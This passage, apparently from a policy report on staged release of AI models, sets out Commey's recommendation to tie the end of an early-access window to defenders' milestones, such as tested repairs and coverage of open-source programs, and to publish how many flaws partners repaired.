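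The length of an early-access window should depend on what defenders have achieved. Commey recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested repairs and coverage of important open-source programs, instead of a date alone. A developer could then extend the window if repairs were behind schedule, or end it early if another open model made further delay pointless. It would also need to publish how many flaws its partners had repaired by the end of the window, so that outsiders could tell whether early access had protected anyone else.
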